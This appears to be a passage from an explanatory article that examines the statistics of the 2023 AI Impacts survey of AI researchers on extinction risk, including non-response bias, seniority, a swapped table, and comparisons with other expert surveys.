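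The 4% figure counts people who were never shown the question as if they had declined to answer it. The software chose at random who saw it, so the relevant response rate is the 17% who took the survey. The smaller group only makes the result less precise. With 162 answers, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the share of all respondents who would have given at least 10% was probably between 42% and 58%. In 2023 the team put the same question to four times as many people, and 51% gave at least 10%.

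Sundin was right about other things. Harris and Tegmark spoke of AI researchers in general, although 83% of those invited had not responded. Both used the loss-of-control question, whose median was twice that of the general extinction question, and left out its words about disempowerment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in the New York Times that over 700 academics had answered the loss-of-control question, but that is roughly how many took the whole survey. Sundin also pointed out that on the impact question, 20% of respondents gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance, while only 9% gave an extremely bad outcome that high a chance. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell checked the same claim about half of AI researchers and was not convinced by the survey either.

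### Skipped questions and early exits

Few people skipped questions in 2023. Even the most skipped question, about when AI could replace AI researchers, got an answer from 90% of those who saw it, and respondents had to answer the impact question to continue. 95% of respondents finished the survey. In 2022 only 73% did, according to Grace and colleagues.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace works out the worst case for 2023, in which the 5% who left early were all less worried than everyone who stayed, and another 5%, who skipped their extinction question, were the least worried of those remaining. The true median would then be the answer that is now about 45% of the way up the ranking from least to most worried, which is still 5%. In the same calculation for 2022, 27% of respondents are missing, so the true median would be only 31% of the way up, where the answer could easily have been below 5%.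 Critics of the 2022 edition therefore had some reason to worry about people dropping out, but the objection has almost no force against 2023.

The finishing rate leaves out the 492 people who opened the 2023 questionnaire and answered nothing. Dietterich, who read the questions and declined, may have been one of them. Grace notes that these people could see at most three pages before the software required an answer, and that only the third page mentioned extinction. If all 492 had answered and put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 57.8% to 48.9%, and the median would drop below 5%. But about 36 of them giving 5% or more would be enough to keep the median where it is.

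### How different the non-respondents would have to be

A response rate of 15% is ordinary for this kind of survey. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys, in which the median rate was 26% but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. This comparison is a fair reply to criticism of the team's recruiting, but it doesn't show that the result is unbiased, since other surveys with low response rates may be biased too.

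The size of any non-response bias depends on how many people did not answer and how far their views differ from those of the people who did. Let *q* be the share of non-respondents who would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Then the share among everyone invited is

0.15 × 57.8% + 0.85 × *q*

The result would be 9% if *q* were zero and 94% if *q* were 100%. The survey can't narrow that range without an assumption about the non-respondents.

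The median would stay at 5% or more only if at least half of everyone invited gave an answer of 5% or more, which requires at least 48.6% of non-respondents to do so. Non-respondents would have to be about nine percentage points less likely than respondents to give such an answer before the headline number changed. That difference is sizeable but conceivable. The 10% median on the loss-of-control question is more fragile, and a difference of less than two points would be enough to change it.

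A boycott by sceptics could produce the nine-point gap. Suppose non-respondents were just like respondents except for a group who stayed away because they disapproved of such surveys, all of whom would have answered below 5%. This group would have to make up about 16% of non-respondents to pull the median below 5%. There is a little evidence on how common such people are. In 2024 the team gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part, and 12 people used it. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from the research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or less attention to present-day problems.

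Two in 12 is 17%, just over the threshold, but 12 volunteers out of tens of thousands are far too few to rely on. Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that the exercise suggested a figure of about 10%, and that even this seems unlikely. At 10%, the median would stay at 5%.

### Evidence about the people who stayed away

The invitation was vague, but curious recipients could have found out that the survey covered extinction, because the emails linked to earlier editions and named AI Impacts and the universities of Oxford and Bonn. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos, including those of AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. Every combination of logos got a response rate of 8% or 9% before reminders. This was not a proper experiment, because she was trying to raise the response rate and changed other things at the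 same time, but a strong effect of the logos would probably have been visible.

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Some groups were less likely to take part than others, and the survey's answers give an idea of how much that matters.

| Group | Participation | How the group answered |
|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Median of 5% for extinction, the same as in academia |
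| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely as average to respond | 59.0% gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, against 57.8% of all respondents |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely as average to respond | Median of 10% for extinction among those who had studied there, against 5% for Europe and North America |

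None of these differences would make the headline figure much too high. Better representation of Asia would probably raise the estimates, and women made up only about one in ten of both respondents and non-respondents. But the team could compare the two groups only on information from public web pages, which seldom include a person's opinion on human extinction. Two professors with the same number of citations may disagree completely about it, and those who find the subject silly may have been less likely to respond.

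Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the option for people with a particular interest in the subject. Grace uses this as a rough upper limit on how many respondents came from the AI safety community, who were probably keener than others to take part. Even if everyone in that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, about 53% of the remaining respondents must have done so too, so the median would still be 5% without the group.

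Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had thought little about the subject gave a median of 5% on the direct extinction questions. They are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote their views on it, so an influx of worried researchers almost certainly did not create the 5%. This is weaker evidence against the opposite possibility, that dismissive researchers stayed away, because they may be missing from this group too. And although these respondents are the least open to suspicion of bias, they had also given the subject the least thought.

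### Junior and senior researchers

Margaret Mitchell ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't do extra work for strangers who email her. She told Scientific American that such surveys attract people who have less email to answer or strongly want to be heard, "so more junior people". Highly cited authors participated at a low rate, which suggests she was right about who responds. The median respondent had also spent only five years in their area of AI.

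Whether this distorts the result depends on how one measures seniority. Among respondents with at least 10,000 citations, 56.3% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same as the overall share. But the share fell steadily with years of experience in the respondent's current field, from 54.4% among those with at least five years to 51.4% among those with at least ten and 48.0% among those with at least twenty, so the median for the most experienced group was below 5%.

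Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect, which seems too strong given the figures on experience. However, they do not list the number of people in each group, and probably few had twenty years in the field, so some of the decline may be due to chance. Even if all the non-respondents had answered like these veterans, the median would have fallen only just below 5%, as 48.0% is barely under the threshold of 48.6%. Most non-respondents can't have been that experienced. Mitchell also worried about losing wisdom, which is a different problem from a shift in the median and can't be measured with these numbers.

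### Two tables that contradict each other

If people with a strong interest in AI's future were over-represented, the effect on the results depends on how far their views differ from everyone else's. The journal paper's figures on this contradict each other. In the faulty table mentioned earlier, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, but the next table gives the same group's median answer as 5%. If 71% had answered above 10%, the median would be above 10% too.

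The figures for extremely good outcomes conflict in the opposite direction. Only 41% of the same group supposedly gave such outcomes more than a 10% chance, yet the group's median was 15%.

The two percentages are almost certainly swapped. If 71% belongs to extremely good outcomes and 41% to extremely bad ones, both conflicts disappear. The table's "greater than 10%" should probably also be "at least 10%", a mistake Grace and colleagues make elsewhere in the paper. According to the table, 68% of those who had thought little gave extremely good outcomes more than 10%, but their median was exactly 10%, so at most half could have done so.

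The swap also fits the overall result, in which 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. With the corrected figures, the share is 34% among people who had thought little and 41% among those who had thought a lot, which leaves 37% to 39% for those in the middle. The mistake was already in the preprint and remained after review and journal publication, even though the table's caption presents the wrong numbers as a finding. Anyone could confirm it quickly with the public data.

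The correction helps defend the survey against the charge of bias. If the printed numbers had been right, recruiting too many interested people would have badly inflated the results. Under the corrected numbers, 34% of a survey made up entirely of people who had thought little about the subject would have put the risk at 10% or more, compared with 38% in the actual survey. Interested researchers were slightly more worried than the rest, but also slightly more likely to expect an extremely good outcome.

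### Which researchers count as the field

The survey covered authors at six venues, which did not include the ethics conferences Mitchell wanted, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society). She told Scientific American that these were the top venues for AI and ethics. People who study AI's current harms are arguably better qualified to judge its effects on society than people who design faster training methods.

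Including these researchers would probably not have changed the headline number. The median on the impact question would have fallen below 5% only if about 420 more people had responded and all of them had answered below 5%. At the survey's response rate, getting that many responses would have meant inviting around 2,800 more authors. The omission could matter more for the survey's questions about bias and inequality, which these researchers know best.

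Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among authors from the original and the added venues. This is only partly reassuring, because the comparison in their appendix covers forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones, not the extinction questions.

Money from funders linked to effective altruism could also affect who takes part, if researchers who dislike the movement recognise the survey and refuse. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied the movement's campaigns on AI, told Scientific American that some people in AI resent its focus on existential risk, which they think comes at the expense of other issues. Grace's reply that much of the money went on reducing bias answers a charge of dishonesty, but researchers could still refuse to answer an honest survey because of who funded it. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she grants that the team could do more, for instance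 by paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the answers change. That would be a good test, because a higher fee should bring in some of the people who don't take part now.

### What other surveys found

Grace and colleagues compare their survey with several that other groups conducted using different samples of experts. These include the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues and a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues of people who had published at computational linguistics conferences. Karger and colleagues' 2022 tournament included AI experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions.

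| Survey | Respondents | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,704 AI authors | HLMI has an extremely bad effect, such as extinction | Median 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 AI authors | The same outcome | Median 2% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 327 language-technology authors | It is plausible that AI decisions cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% agreed |
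| Karger and colleagues, 2022 | AI experts, part of a group of 59 specialists | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Karger and colleagues, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |

Zhang and colleagues' survey is the closest to an independent repeat. It had a higher response rate, about 20%, and a lower median, 2%. Changing opinions over time probably don't explain the difference, because the AI Impacts median was 5% both before and after. The 2% median is therefore a good reason not to treat 5% as a settled fact about the field, although it doesn't show which survey had the more typical respondents.

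The tournament asked only about extinction before 2100, so its estimates should be lower than answers that also cover disempowerment. The AI experts' estimate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10%, is compatible with the survey's 5%. The superforecasters' interval of 0.10% to 0.75% is far below 5%, and the difference in wording seems too small to explain the gap. Better recruiting of AI researchers would not remove that disagreement, because it is about whether to trust the judgement of AI experts or superforecasters.

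In 2025 O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London published a newer and larger survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, that seems at first to contradict the AI Impacts results. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported that answers to an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", were very different from the headlines about doom. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in what appears to be the same survey, 51% thought AI research would inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most tasks), and 24% disagreed.

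The larger sample doesn't make this survey more representative. Grace points out in the AI Impacts FAQ that the survey's response rate was only 4%, that the paper doesn't clearly explain how invitees were chosen, and that a fifth of the completed questionnaires were apparently excluded. These criticisms are reasonable, although Grace leads a rival survey.

The two surveys may not disagree much, because people can worry about more than one thing. Grace and colleagues asked about eleven worrying scenarios, and the largest share of respondents, 86%, thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share who thought it deserved extreme concern.
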